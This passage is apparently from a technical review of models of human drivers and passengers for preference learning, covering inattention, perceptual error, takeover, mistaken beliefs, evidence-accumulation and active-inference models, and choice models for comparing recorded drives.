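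Value-guided construal has a gap, because finding the value of a simplified picture seems to require planning with the full one. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people instead start with almost nothing in mind, imagine moving along a path, and add each object as they are about to run into it. In the paper's reanalysis of the maze data, the two theories predicted memory of obstacles almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the new theory and 0.93 for value-guided construal.

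The gap was much wider in two experiments where the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 for the just-in-time theory and 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. This setup puts the older theory at a disadvantage, since people had to uncover an obstacle before they could know it was irrelevant. But drivers are often in the same position, because they have to look in the mirror to find out whether it shows anything relevant.

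The theories also predict different oversights. Suppose two lanes look equally good but roadworks block one further on. Under value-guided construal, the driver tends to keep the roadworks in mind because they affect which lane is better. Under the just-in-time theory, a driver who first imagines taking the clear lane never thinks about the roadworks.

### Three tests on simulated drivers

Banerjee and colleagues first tested their method in a grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. Drivers gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a cone, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. Ice had no penalty of its own, but it made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They created 1,000 simulated drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for each kind of object, and recorded five drives by each driver in each of 25 layouts.

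The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but it was much less accurate for parked cars. Failing to notice a parked car in the way turns a gain of 100 points into a loss of 100, so even a bias of −50 rarely stops the driver from noticing it. The method is therefore weakest for the most dangerous objects. This is also a problem for the theory, because real drivers sometimes overlook things that could kill them, and the model can produce such a lapse only with a very large bias.

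In the second test, Banerjee and colleagues checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could imitate an inattentive driver by attributing unusual preferences to them. They simulated 100 drives by someone who tended to ignore ice and notice cones. They gave the method the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving over ice between cones. It could also adjust the rationality coefficient, the rate of purely random actions and the discount on later rewards.

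Even with all these adjustments, the imitation was poor. The original driver crossed the two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the imitation mostly crossed the first and avoided the second. It was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A likely reason is that a driver who enjoys ice knows it is slippery and plans for a skid, while a driver who hasn't noticed the ice does not.

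Banerjee and colleagues looked for a layout in which the rival method would fail, so this result doesn't show how often it fails. A reward that could differ for every square of the grid might also have come closer. Still, the example shows that inattention is not always equivalent to a simple preference.

The third test used ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, chosen because the driver had to yield, merge or change lanes. A program already trained to drive in the simulator controlled the car, and the researchers simulated inattention by hiding vehicles from the program. In one motorway scene, it steered round a slower vehicle when it was shown only that vehicle, but crashed when it was shown only a vehicle behind.

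The biases concerned how far a vehicle was from straight ahead, how much its heading differed from the driver's, and whether it was getting closer. Banerjee and colleagues chose them because earlier work links such cues to how well drivers perceive hazards. They simulated 215 drivers with different biases and recorded 12 minutes of driving for each, split into 80 nine-second drives. The method recovered all three biases reliably, and trials with up to 75 minutes of driving suggested that its accuracy levelled off at about 12 minutes.

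This test limited every construal to exactly one vehicle to keep the calculation manageable. A scene with 15 vehicles then has 15 construals instead of 32,768. But every construal also requires the same mental effort, so the effort term cancels out. The test therefore leaves out the theory's central trade-off between knowing more and thinking less.

Although the traffic in these tests was real, every driver was simulated using the model that the method assumes. The results show that 12 minutes can be enough if that model is right, but they provide no evidence that it describes people accurately.

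The method also requires knowing the driver's rewards in advance. At the junction, a driver with no bias might lose only 3 points for cutting in front of a cyclist. This driver then loses just 1 point overall by overlooking the cyclist, the same as they lose by keeping the cyclist in mind, so they notice half of all cyclists. They behave exactly like the driver who loses 6 points and has a bias of −3, so an engineer who doesn't know the rewards can't tell the two apart at this junction.

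Finally, each simulated driver kept the same construal throughout the drive. No single construal fits a driver who overlooks a cyclist for two seconds, then spots them and brakes hard. Banerjee and colleagues suggest letting the construal change when something new appears.

### Seeing something but misjudging its distance

People can also notice a car but misjudge where it is. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) models this for pedestrians, and later work applies the same idea to drivers. The modelled pedestrian judges a car's distance from its angle below the horizon, with a random error in the angle. For someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the road, a half-degree error can make a car 30 metres away seem 26 metres away, and one 60 metres away seem 45 metres away.

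The simulated pedestrian combines successive glimpses into a best estimate of the car's position and speed. Reinforcement learning then finds the crossing strategy that earns the highest reward given the pedestrian's perceptual errors. The behaviour is "boundedly optimal", meaning the best that someone with such eyesight could do. The reward is higher for crossing safely and soon, and it can include a penalty for crossing in front of a car that is looming, or growing rapidly in view.

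Wang and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier virtual-reality experiment with 20 people. Each person saw a car approach in 14 scenarios, six in which it kept its speed and eight in which it braked to a stop, and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. For each person, the researchers tried a grid of values for the visual error and the looming penalty, and kept the pair that made that person's 14 responses most probable. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is lower for better models:

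| Model | Fitted parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | Average error in mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sight, no looming penalty | 0 | −1289 | 2578 | 2.90 s |
| Looming penalty only | 20 | −594 | 1227 | 0.94 s |
| Visual error only | 20 | −588 | 1215 | 1.30 s |
| Both, fitted to each person | 40 | −533 | 1146 | 0.34 s |
| Both, same values for everyone | 2 | −547 | 1098 | 0.36 s |

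The visual error is a perceptual limit, whereas the looming penalty is a preference. Either one alone explains the crossings about equally well, so an engineer who considered only one could easily mistake poor sight for fear, or the reverse. The combined model does better because the two have different effects. Only the models with visual error reproduce how a car's speed affects which gaps people accept, and only those with the looming penalty reproduce people's readiness to cross early when a car is stopping well short of them.

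The model with the same two values for everyone has the best AIC. Fourteen crossings per person were therefore too few to justify separate values for each person, so a short recording may not be enough to measure one driver's eyesight.

The effect of speed is the most interesting result for preference learning. When a car is a given number of seconds away, people are more willing to cross if it is moving faster and is therefore farther away. Earlier researchers called this a bias. In the model, it arises from visual error alone, as part of the best available strategy, although Wang and colleagues say they can't fully explain why. An engineer who assumed that people see perfectly might instead conclude that they are less afraid of fast cars.

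### Taking back control from automation

A driver who has been watching a video while the car drove itself has only seconds to work out what is happening on the road when taking over. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the pedestrian model to this takeover. Its simulated driver has four adjustable limits: the error in judging nearby distances, the error in judging far ones, the looming penalty, and a delay of up to two seconds between deciding and acting.

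The data came from 41 people aged 20 to 35, who sat in a real car cockpit surrounded by screens. The car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h towards roadworks in its lane, then asked the person to take over, brake and move right. Before the request, people watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. Each person did this 32 times, for a total of 1,312 takeovers.

Sun and colleagues estimate the four limits while the person is driving, with a method called a particle filter:

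1. It starts with 20 different guesses at the limits.
2. For each guess, it simulates the last half-second of driving and compares the result with what the driver did.
3. It gives more weight to the guesses that matched best, shifts them all slightly at random, and repeats this as new data arrive.
4. It uses the weighted average to simulate the next three seconds and issues a warning if the simulated driver crashes.

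The researchers tested the warnings on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision:

| Model | Warned at least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits estimated during the takeover | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without these limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Every vehicle keeps its speed and heading | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

These figures leave out false alarms, so a system that warned all the time would score 100% in every column. The 200 collisions were 57.3% of the total, which implies that nearly three-quarters of takeovers ended safely, and a driver might soon ignore a system that gave warnings in those too. The study also lacks a comparison with a simulated driver who has typical, fixed limits, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from tracking each person and how much from assuming that people react late and see imperfectly.

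Half a second is also very little data for estimating four numbers. If a driver takes more than half a second to act on a decision, nothing they decide during that window affects the car within it. Delays of one and two seconds should therefore look the same, unless the simulation carries over earlier decisions.

Sun and colleagues used eye tracking to check whether the estimates reflected what was happening in the driver's mind. They marked the periods when an estimated limit was unusually high and checked whether the driver's eye movements were also unusual during those periods. On average, more than 75% of the periods of high visual error overlapped with unusual eye movements, as did about 66% of the periods with a high looming penalty.

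This support is weaker than it seems, because any overlap counted, however brief. For visual error, Sun and colleagues also classed gaze as unusual if it was in the most scattered 25% or the most concentrated 10%, and rules about unsteady gaze added more unusual moments. With so much of the drive classed as unusual, many overlaps would occur by chance, and they don't report how many. About half of the unusual gaze periods matched no rise in estimated visual error.

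The model can help to predict a takeover, but we can learn little from it about what the driver wants. The researchers set all the rewards by hand except the looming penalty, so if a driver values speed or comfort more or less than the others do, the method can only attribute the difference to one of the four limits.

### Mistaken beliefs about the vehicle

A driver may see everything correctly and still be wrong about how the vehicle will respond. Suppose someone driving a loaded van at 20 m/s starts braking 67 metres before a stop line, pressing the pedal hard enough to slow an empty van at 3 m/s². The loaded van slows at only 2 m/s². Halfway to the line, the driver realises this and has to brake at 4 m/s² the rest of the way. They planned a gentle stop, but an engineer who assumes they knew how the van would respond will infer that they don't mind a hard one.

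Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, provide a general method for estimating such beliefs from behaviour. They credit earlier researchers with more specialised versions, including one for people controlling a device through a brain implant and another for students playing educational games. Their method keeps noisy rationality but calculates the value of each action from the person's beliefs about its effects:

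Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)).

T gives the probability that the person assigns to each next situation s′, which may differ from the true probability. The person first performs tasks with known rewards, and the method finds the T that makes their actions most probable. It then holds this T fixed while inferring unknown rewards in new tasks.

One task is not enough, because the method could explain any action by assuming the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. With several tasks that have different goals, the same beliefs must explain the actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also sometimes restrict the beliefs to outcomes that some available action could really produce.

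In one simulation, a user steered a point towards a target as if it had no inertia. They expected each key press to set the point's speed, when it actually changed the speed, so they kept overshooting. The method recovered this belief correctly. In another simulation, the user had mixed up the controls, and standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the right rewards until it used the estimated beliefs. Learning the beliefs and rewards at the same time worked much less well.

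The test with people used the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, as Hong and colleagues later did. Twelve people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues then added an assistant that worked out where each player expected to go and chose the controls that would actually take them there. With the assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often.

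This supports the idea that the players held a mistaken belief, but doesn't prove it. Someone who knows how fast the game runs but reacts slowly would also play as if it were slower, and the same assistant might help them. The assistant learned from earlier players rather than from the person using it, so the result concerns an error that most players shared. The equivalent for driving would be to give people known goals on a test track, such as stopping at a line as smoothly as possible, before inferring their preferences on the road.

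### Separating not seeing from not caring

Gaze is the most direct extra evidence. The careful driver at the cycle lane misses 30% of cyclists and turns in front of 28% of all cyclists. If an eye tracker shows which cyclists the driver saw, the engineer will find that the driver turned in front of only 2% of those. A driver who sees every cyclist but minds half as much would turn in front of 27% of them.

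The eye tracker has to identify the object, not just the general direction of the gaze. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) describes a system for predicting which object a driver is looking at in real traffic. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) addresses a similar problem by matching the driver's point of gaze to the image from a forward-facing camera.

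A driver can look straight at a cyclist without registering them, or notice one out of the corner of an eye. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that looking at the road is only weakly related to taking over safely. According to *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), gaze measures used to detect distraction may also change with traffic and cruise control use, so an engineer should compare drivers in similar conditions.

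Records of what blocked the driver's view can help even without an eye tracker. If the car's sensors or a roadside camera show that a van hid the cyclist until the last second, the driver's approach up to that point is no evidence of how much they care about that cyclist. The driver's behaviour after the cyclist comes into view is much more informative, if there is still time to react.

Hazard-detection tests directly measure what drivers notice. An experimenter could pause a simulator just after the turn and ask the driver where the cyclist was, much as Ho and colleagues asked people which obstacles had been in a maze. However, people may forget something they noticed, and drivers who expect such questions will probably look around more than usual.

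Even a perfect record of what the driver noticed would not show whether the driver cares about cyclists, because people who care little about cyclists have less reason to look for them. An engineer can test this by pointing the cyclist out, for example with a light in the wing mirror, and recording what the driver does next. A careful driver who had missed the cyclist will usually wait, while an indifferent one will usually turn anyway.

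## How does a driving decision form over time?

A driver about to turn across a cycle lane may press the accelerator, spot a cyclist and lift off again. A one-shot choice model such as noisy rationality represents only the driver's final choice to wait, not how long they took to decide or whether they hesitated or changed their mind.

Those details can distinguish drivers who make the same choices equally often. Evidence-accumulation models use them by assuming that evidence for a choice builds up over time until the driver commits to it. Psychologists developed these models for laboratory tasks, such as judging which way something is moving. The best known of these models is the drift-diffusion model.

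### A running tally at the junction

Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country where traffic keeps to the right. In the drift-diffusion model, the driver keeps a running tally x of the evidence for going. The tally starts at zero, rises while the gap in traffic looks large enough, and falls while the gap looks too small. The driver goes if the tally reaches an upper boundary and waits if it reaches a lower one.

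Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, describe the change in the tally at each moment as

dx = a(T + cD − g)dt + dW.

T is the time until the oncoming car arrives, D is its distance, and c sets how much distance counts compared with time. The critical gap, g, is the gap at which the evidence favours neither option. The sensitivity, a, sets how strongly the gap moves the tally, and the drift is a times the bracketed term. The last term, dW, is random noise.

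The drift changes while the driver is deciding. With invented values of c = 0.02 and g = 7, a car 5 seconds and 120 metres away gives a total of 7.4, which is above g and so favours going. The car is travelling at 24 m/s, so the total falls by about 1.5 per second. After just over a quarter of a second, it drops below g and the evidence favours waiting. A driver who has not yet committed may then hesitate.

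### Two drivers who accept the same gaps

If the drift has a constant value v and the boundaries stay at b and −b, the model gives two simple formulas:

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vb))

Average decision time = (b/v) × tanh(vb)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as vb grows. The first formula is noisy rationality again, with v in place of the difference in reward and 2b in place of β. The second has no counterpart in a one-shot model. Here are two drivers facing the same gap:

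| Driver | Drift | Boundary | Accepts the gap | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.35 | 80% | 0.10 s |
| Careful | 1 | 0.69 | 80% | 0.42 s |

The quick driver gathers evidence about the gap twice as fast as the other driver but needs only half as much to decide. If this holds at every gap, both drivers accept each gap at the same rate but their decision times differ by a factor of four. Recorded choices alone therefore cannot distinguish the two drivers, no matter how many there are.

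The difference matters to an engineer who wants to help them. Both drivers wrongly reject a good gap 20% of the time. With the careful driver's boundary, the quick driver would reject it only 6% of the time and take 0.2 seconds longer. The careful driver already takes their time, so a clearer view of the oncoming car would probably help them more.

Timing data can therefore separate two quantities that can be estimated only as a product from choices alone. However, the drift may be low either because the driver is bad at judging gaps or because they hardly mind whether they go now or wait, so it doesn't measure preference alone.

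### Boundaries that close with the gap

A driver at a junction can't gather evidence indefinitely, because the chance to go is disappearing. Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore move the boundaries towards zero as the oncoming car approaches:

b(T) = b₀ / (1 + exp(−k(T − τ))).

The boundary is half of b₀ when the time gap equals τ, and k sets how abruptly it falls as the gap shrinks. With b₀ = 1, k = 1 and τ = 4 seconds, the boundary is 0.88 at a gap of 6 seconds, 0.50 at 4 seconds and 0.12 at 2 seconds.

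In noisy-rationality terms, β is now smaller when the gap is shorter. If the drift at a 4-second gap is −1, the evidence favours waiting. If we hold the boundary at 0.50 for simplicity, the driver goes 27% of the time. With the wider boundary of 0.88, they would go only 15% of the time. An engineer who fits one β to every gap could wrongly attribute the extra risky turns to a taste for risk rather than to time pressure.

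### Sixteen drivers and nine gaps

To test the model, Zgonnikov and colleagues put 16 people aged 22 to 34 in a driving simulator. Each drove eight routes with 15 left turns per route. Drivers had to stop at the line before each left turn, and when they stopped, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away, due to arrive in 4, 5 or 6 seconds. The car's appearance marked exactly when the decision began, which is usually impossible to tell from recorded traffic.

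The analysis covered 1,878 turns. On average, participants went ahead of the oncoming car 47% of the time, and more often when the gap was larger in time or distance. They also took longer to press the accelerator when the time gap was longer, but distance had no clear effect on response time.

The most informative finding is that drivers respond more slowly when the time gap is longer. With fixed boundaries, a longer gap should make them go sooner, because evidence for going builds up faster. With closing boundaries, a longer gap also means that the driver needs more evidence, which can outweigh the faster buildup and so slow the response.

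The model has eight parameters: the six in the equations, plus the average and spread of the time taken to see the car and move the foot. For each participant, a search algorithm searched for values that matched how often they went and how their response times were distributed. The fitted model reproduced the response times of all 16 participants and the choices of most, but described one participant's choices poorly.

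The researchers then fitted the model to the group average for eight of the nine gaps and predicted the ninth, repeating this for each gap. The predictions were close except for response times when the car was 150 metres and 4 seconds away. That car was travelling at 135 km/h in a city, so the failure is not very worrying. The test shows that the model can predict an average driver's behaviour at a new gap, but not that it can predict a particular driver's.

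Two simpler models kept the boundaries fixed, one with a constant drift and the other with a changing drift. Both matched the choices as well as the full model, but neither reproduced the effect of the time gap on response times. Zgonnikov and colleagues conclude that changing drift and closing boundaries are both essential. The comparison supports the need for closing boundaries more than the need for changing drift, because neither simpler model combined closing boundaries with a constant drift.

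The experiment could time decisions to go, from when the driver pressed the accelerator, but not decisions to wait, so the fit uses only half of the timing information that laboratory studies normally have. Up to 15% of "go" trials may also contain a change of mind, in which the driver accelerated and then stopped before turning. Some of these drivers may instead have been rolling forward after deciding to wait.

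### Confidence, overtaking and crossing the road

In a later simulator study, *How Sure is the Driver?*, 17 people rated their confidence in their left-turn decisions. They were more confident when they accepted larger gaps, rejected smaller ones, or decided faster. An earlier account of the experiment, *Are you sure?* (2024), compares models that use a single tally of evidence with models in which two tallies race, one for going and one for waiting. According to a review by Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), *Knowing When to Move*, choices and response times could not distinguish these models. The confidence ratings favoured a single tally that kept changing after the decision, which might also explain how drivers reverse decisions.

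*A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) adds the driver's own speed to the left-turn model. The model fitted the response times only if faster drivers started with their tally closer to the boundary for overtaking. This starting point is a bias towards overtaking before the driver weighs any evidence about the gap, much like the habits in the information-cost model.

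The evidence for closing boundaries in the review's 28 publications is mixed. Closing boundaries improved the fit in a study of pedestrians crossing a road, but not in a second left-turn study, where the oncoming car sped up or slowed down, or in a second overtaking study. Two studies, one of them on yellow lights, found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate time gaps, a pattern that a steadily closing boundary can't produce. The review's overview doesn't include merging onto a motorway, so it is unclear how well these results apply to that task.

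A pedestrian study especially relevant to preference learning compared a drift based on the car's arrival time with one based on how much the pedestrian expected to gain by crossing. Recordings of brain activity agreed better with the second, which suggests that the accumulated evidence may track something closer to reward than to a judgement of the gap alone.

Bontje and colleagues also report that accumulation models don't always perform best. In one study of braking, a statistical regression did better, and in one of crossing, a model with a simple perceptual threshold matched more of the data. Most of the studies that estimated parameters pooled their participants, and most did not test the model on new data. Pooling is a serious weakness for learning one person's preferences, since a single set of parameters for quick and careful drivers may describe neither. The reviewers are also mostly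 assessing their own work, since 23 of the 28 publications have at least one of them as a co-author.

### Acting to see what one expects

A drift-diffusion model explains how a driver chooses between going and waiting, but not why they might creep forward for a better view. Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, explains both. It assumes that people act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer, such as an open road at a comfortable speed, and to reduce their uncertainty.

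A driver compares plans by their expected free energy, G, and chooses the plan with the lowest:

G(plan) = −Σ [E[log p(o)] + I(o; s)].

The sum runs over future moments. The distribution p(o) gives a high probability to observations the driver prefers, so log p(o) acts as a reward and the first term, E[log p(o)], as an expected reward. The second term, I(o; s), is how much the driver expects to learn about the true situation s from their observations o.

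Suppose a parked van hides one end of a pedestrian crossing, and the driver thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is about to step out. Keeping speed scores 0 if nobody is there and −4 if the driver has to brake hard. Slowing down scores −0.5 for lost time, or −1.5 if someone is there, but it lets the driver see behind the van in time. Finding out whether someone is there is worth 0.33, the entropy of a 10% chance.

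| Plan | Expected preference | Information | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Slow down | −0.6 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The driver slows down even though keeping speed has the better expected preference. An engineer who left the information term out of the model would conclude that the driver dislikes speed even when the view is clear.

However, a driver who cares only about reward may also slow down if their plan includes stopping when someone appears and carrying on when nobody does, so slowing down is not proof of active inference. The result in the table also depends on the scale of the preferences. If we double every preference score, G is 0.80 for keeping speed and 0.87 for slowing down, so the driver keeps going. A change in β can cancel a change of scale in noisy rationality but not here, so the numbers a researcher picks for the preferences directly affect what the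 simulated driver does.

In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) applied this principle to driving past an object that blocks the view and to dividing one's gaze between the road and another task. In both cases, minimising G produced human-like caution without a separate rule for each situation.

### Collisions that people fail to avoid

By default, such a driver reacts to emergencies far too quickly because it reconsiders its whole plan at every step. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, solve this by having the simulated driver look for a new plan only when its accumulated surprise reaches a threshold. Surprise here is how far the current plan falls short of the driver's preferences, and the model adds it to a running total at every step. The simulated driver also expects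 others to follow traffic rules until someone breaks one.

The researchers adjusted the parameters by hand until the model matched human behaviour in two situations, one where the car in front brakes suddenly and one where an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. Most people in a British simulator study escaped into the opposite lane when the angle was steep and towards the edge of the road when it was shallow, but crashed when it was medium. The model reproduced this pattern. It was less accurate about timing at the shallow angle, where it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

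Some of the simulated crashes came from limited planning. When the driver could consider ten times as many plans, the crash rate at the medium angle fell from 82% to 52%.

The best test of the model was a third situation, for which the researchers changed no parameters. In a Canadian simulator study, a car turned right into the participant's path, either after waiting at the line or without stopping. Each version had 26 participants. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. Like them, the model usually avoided the car that had waited and often hit the car that hadn't.

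Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the running tally, the simulated driver reacted much too soon and avoided every collision with the car that didn't stop. Without the expectation that others follow the rules, it avoided nearly all collisions. Removing the information term made almost no difference, which the researchers had expected because a driver in an emergency can do little to learn more. These human data therefore support delayed replanning, uncertain predictions and trust in traffic rules, but not the information term, which sets active inference apart from ordinary planning.

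### Who goes first, and how it feels

*Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) simulates two such drivers on crossing paths. Each predicts the other's movements and replans when surprise builds up, but doesn't reason in levels about what the other is thinking. A car that started at least 5 metres ahead always went first. When neither car had a head start, both drivers stopped and stayed put in about half of the 50 simulations.

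Stop signs and a "first come, first go" rule reduced these deadlocks to 20%. Letting drivers ask each other's intentions and signal that they would yield eliminated them, with or without the rules. A driver asks when the information is worth more than the effort of signalling, set at 0.125. At that value, a driver with no stop sign to obey will ask unless they are about 97% sure what the other intends. But when one car signalled that it would yield and then kept its speed, collisions happened mostly when the other car led by roughly 3.5 to 5.5 metres, because going first looked safe at that distance but wasn't.

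This model has not been compared with human data, and its new parameters were mostly set by hand. One change made the simulated driver more insistent on its preferred speed, to prevent deadlocks where rules or signals had already removed the danger. The low deadlock rates may therefore partly reflect the tuning.

*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) calculates two aspects of emotion from the same kind of model. Valence, or how good or bad the driver feels, is how much better or worse the outlook is than the driver's recent plans predicted. Arousal, or how alert the driver is, depends on how uncertain they are about whether they will crash. In 128 simulations of an oncoming car and 128 of a junction, arousal rose and valence fell when the other driver broke the rules, and both recovered once the simulated driver found a way out of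 danger.

The researchers compared these patterns with published findings on emotion but did not measure anyone's feelings. Their formula for arousal is based on uncertainty, which is greatest when the chance of a crash is 50%. Oddly, this means a driver who is 99% sure of crashing would be less than a tenth as aroused as one who thinks the chance is 50%.

### Could such a model ever be wrong?

One objection to these models is that they can describe almost any behaviour. In active inference, a researcher can choose preferences that make the model predict whatever driving was observed. A driver who slows beside the van may prefer low speeds, want a better view or worry about a pedestrian, and the model can represent all three reasons.

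The usual reply is that the model must use the same parameters to explain both what drivers do and when they do it. The left-turn experiment shows that this constraint is real, since two models fitted the choices but not the times. The collision model met it, but failed in the same way when the researchers removed its running tally.

The strength of this reply depends on the data behind it. The left-turn model has eight parameters that an algorithm fitted to each person, and it predicted gaps left out of the group fit. The collision model has hand-set parameters but passed a test in a new situation. The models of crossing paths and emotion have not been tested on left-out data or in new situations, so their results show what the theory can produce rather than what drivers do.

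Setting parameters by hand also doesn't show how many other settings would have worked equally well. Schumann and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how they feel about braking and swerving, and that changing the model's preferences might reproduce those differences. Doing this for each driver would be a form of preference learning, but an engineer would first need to know whether a different threshold for surprise could also explain a late swerve.

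## Which choice model fits people who judge a car's driving?

A passenger comparing two recorded drives isn't steering and can usually take their time, so limits on planning and reaction matter less than they do for a driver, and memory, framing and felt risk matter more. The passenger has to remember the first clip while watching the second, their answer may depend on what they consider normal, and a clip can frighten them even if nothing bad happens in it.

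Memory alone can reverse which of two clips a person prefers. Suppose one clip has a single lurch worth −5 points and another has 20 small ones worth −0.5 each. The first clip is better in total, at −5 points against −10, but someone who remembers only the worst moment of each will prefer the second.

### Choosing which clips to show

The usual method starts with a wide distribution over the possible weights w and narrows it with each answer. By Bayes' rule,

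p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w),

where P(answer | w) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person with weights w would give that answer.

Sadigh and colleagues choose each new pair so that the answer will remove as much of this distribution as possible, whichever clip the person picks. Each pair gets the score

min(E[1 − P(A)], E[1 − P(B)]),

where P(A) is the probability of preferring clip A and E is the average over the current distribution. The two terms always add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 0.5. Unfortunately, two identical clips also score 0.5, because a person with any weights would pick each one half the time. Their answer would teach the engineer nothing.

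*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) addresses such problems by also considering how confidently the person can answer. The method picks the pair with the highest mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the engineer knew the weights. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and a person with the first would choose clip A 90% of the time, while a person with the second would choose it 10% of the time. This pair also scores 0.5 under the older rule, but its mutual information is 0.53 bits, compared with zero for the identical clips.

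Finding the best pair for each question took 79 seconds in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving simulator. They reduced this to about 5.5 seconds per question by generating ten questions at a time. Their preferred method starts with the 200 most informative pairs, then repeatedly finds the two most alike and discards the less informative one until ten are left.

They then asked ten people to compare 150 pairs of clips each. The reward had four features: staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving, but the researchers judged this informally, in a scenario where they fixed the speed and the learned reward controlled only the steering. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, add that participants had been told to aim for safe and efficient driving, which may partly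 explain why most of them had similar weights.

Two participants had different weights on avoiding collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, while the second regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The second participant may have cared about collisions as much as anyone but interpreted the clips differently, and the standard formula can't represent that difference in interpretation.

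Poor predictions can also come from missing features rather than the wrong choice model. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) kept the standard choice model but used a neural network to learn one extra feature for each person. They asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each, then tested the predictions on another 75. The extra feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for all but one driver. An engineer who had changed only the choice model might have attributed some of that improvement to a bias.

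Katz and colleagues also found that the most informative questions can be absurd, such as a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and a car that left the road and drove backwards. They instead showed people pairs in which each drive was the best one for some plausible set of weights.

### Putting another model into the same formula

To use a different choice model, an engineer can keep the Bradley-Terry formula and replace each clip's reward with another score. The score can be a prospect-theory value or the negative of a worst-case cost. It can also be the negative of regret, which measures how much worse the car's actions were than the best ones available:

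regret(ξ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

V*(sₜ) is the expected reward from situation sₜ if the car drives as well as possible from then on. Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected reward if the car first takes the action aₜ shown in the clip and then drives as well as possible. A clip of perfect driving therefore has zero regret.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model because the usual model adds up only the rewards within a clip. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it leaves out the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The regret model also ranks the second clip higher, because it takes into account the situation the car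 is in when each clip ends.

The usual model has another weakness when clips are the same length. Adding 10 points per second to the reward raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted answers stay the same, even though the best plan may now be never to arrive, since every second of driving earns points. A regret-based model avoids this problem because changing which plan is best also changes the regret of each clip.

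To test the model, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a simple delivery game, where a van must cross a grid to its destination without hitting a sheep. They collected 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.69 for guessing 50/50, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. At those losses, the total-reward model gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 54%, and the regret model roughly 57%. The improvement is small, but the rewards learned with the regret model also led to better deliveries.

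The experiment supports counting where a clip starts and ends, but it can't show whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly, because nothing in the game happened by chance. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is presented. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) builds on this possibility by trying to get people to answer the way a preference model assumes.

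If people do answer according to regret, an engineer who assumes they answer according to total reward will misinterpret their answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake. The engineer would learn how each action compares with the best one available. That quantity is zero for every best action, however pleasant or unpleasant the result.

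### One overtaking manoeuvre, five explanations

Suppose a passenger watches two clips of a car behind a lorry. In clip A, the car overtakes and returns to its lane safely. In clip B, it stays behind. Overtaking earns 4 points for the time saved, but the passenger knows it carried a 5% chance of an emergency with an oncoming car, which would have lost the car c points. The passenger chooses B 73% of the time in pairs like this. With β = 1, clip B must therefore score 1 point more than clip A.

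The engineer wants to find c, which is the weight on safety. Using Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters for prospect theory, the answers are:

| Score for each clip | Value of c that explains the answers |
|---|---|
| Total reward shown in the clip | None |
| Regret | 100 |
| Average of the worst 20% of cases | 20 |
| Prospect theory, with staying behind as neutral | 25 |
| Prospect theory, with getting past as neutral | 56 |

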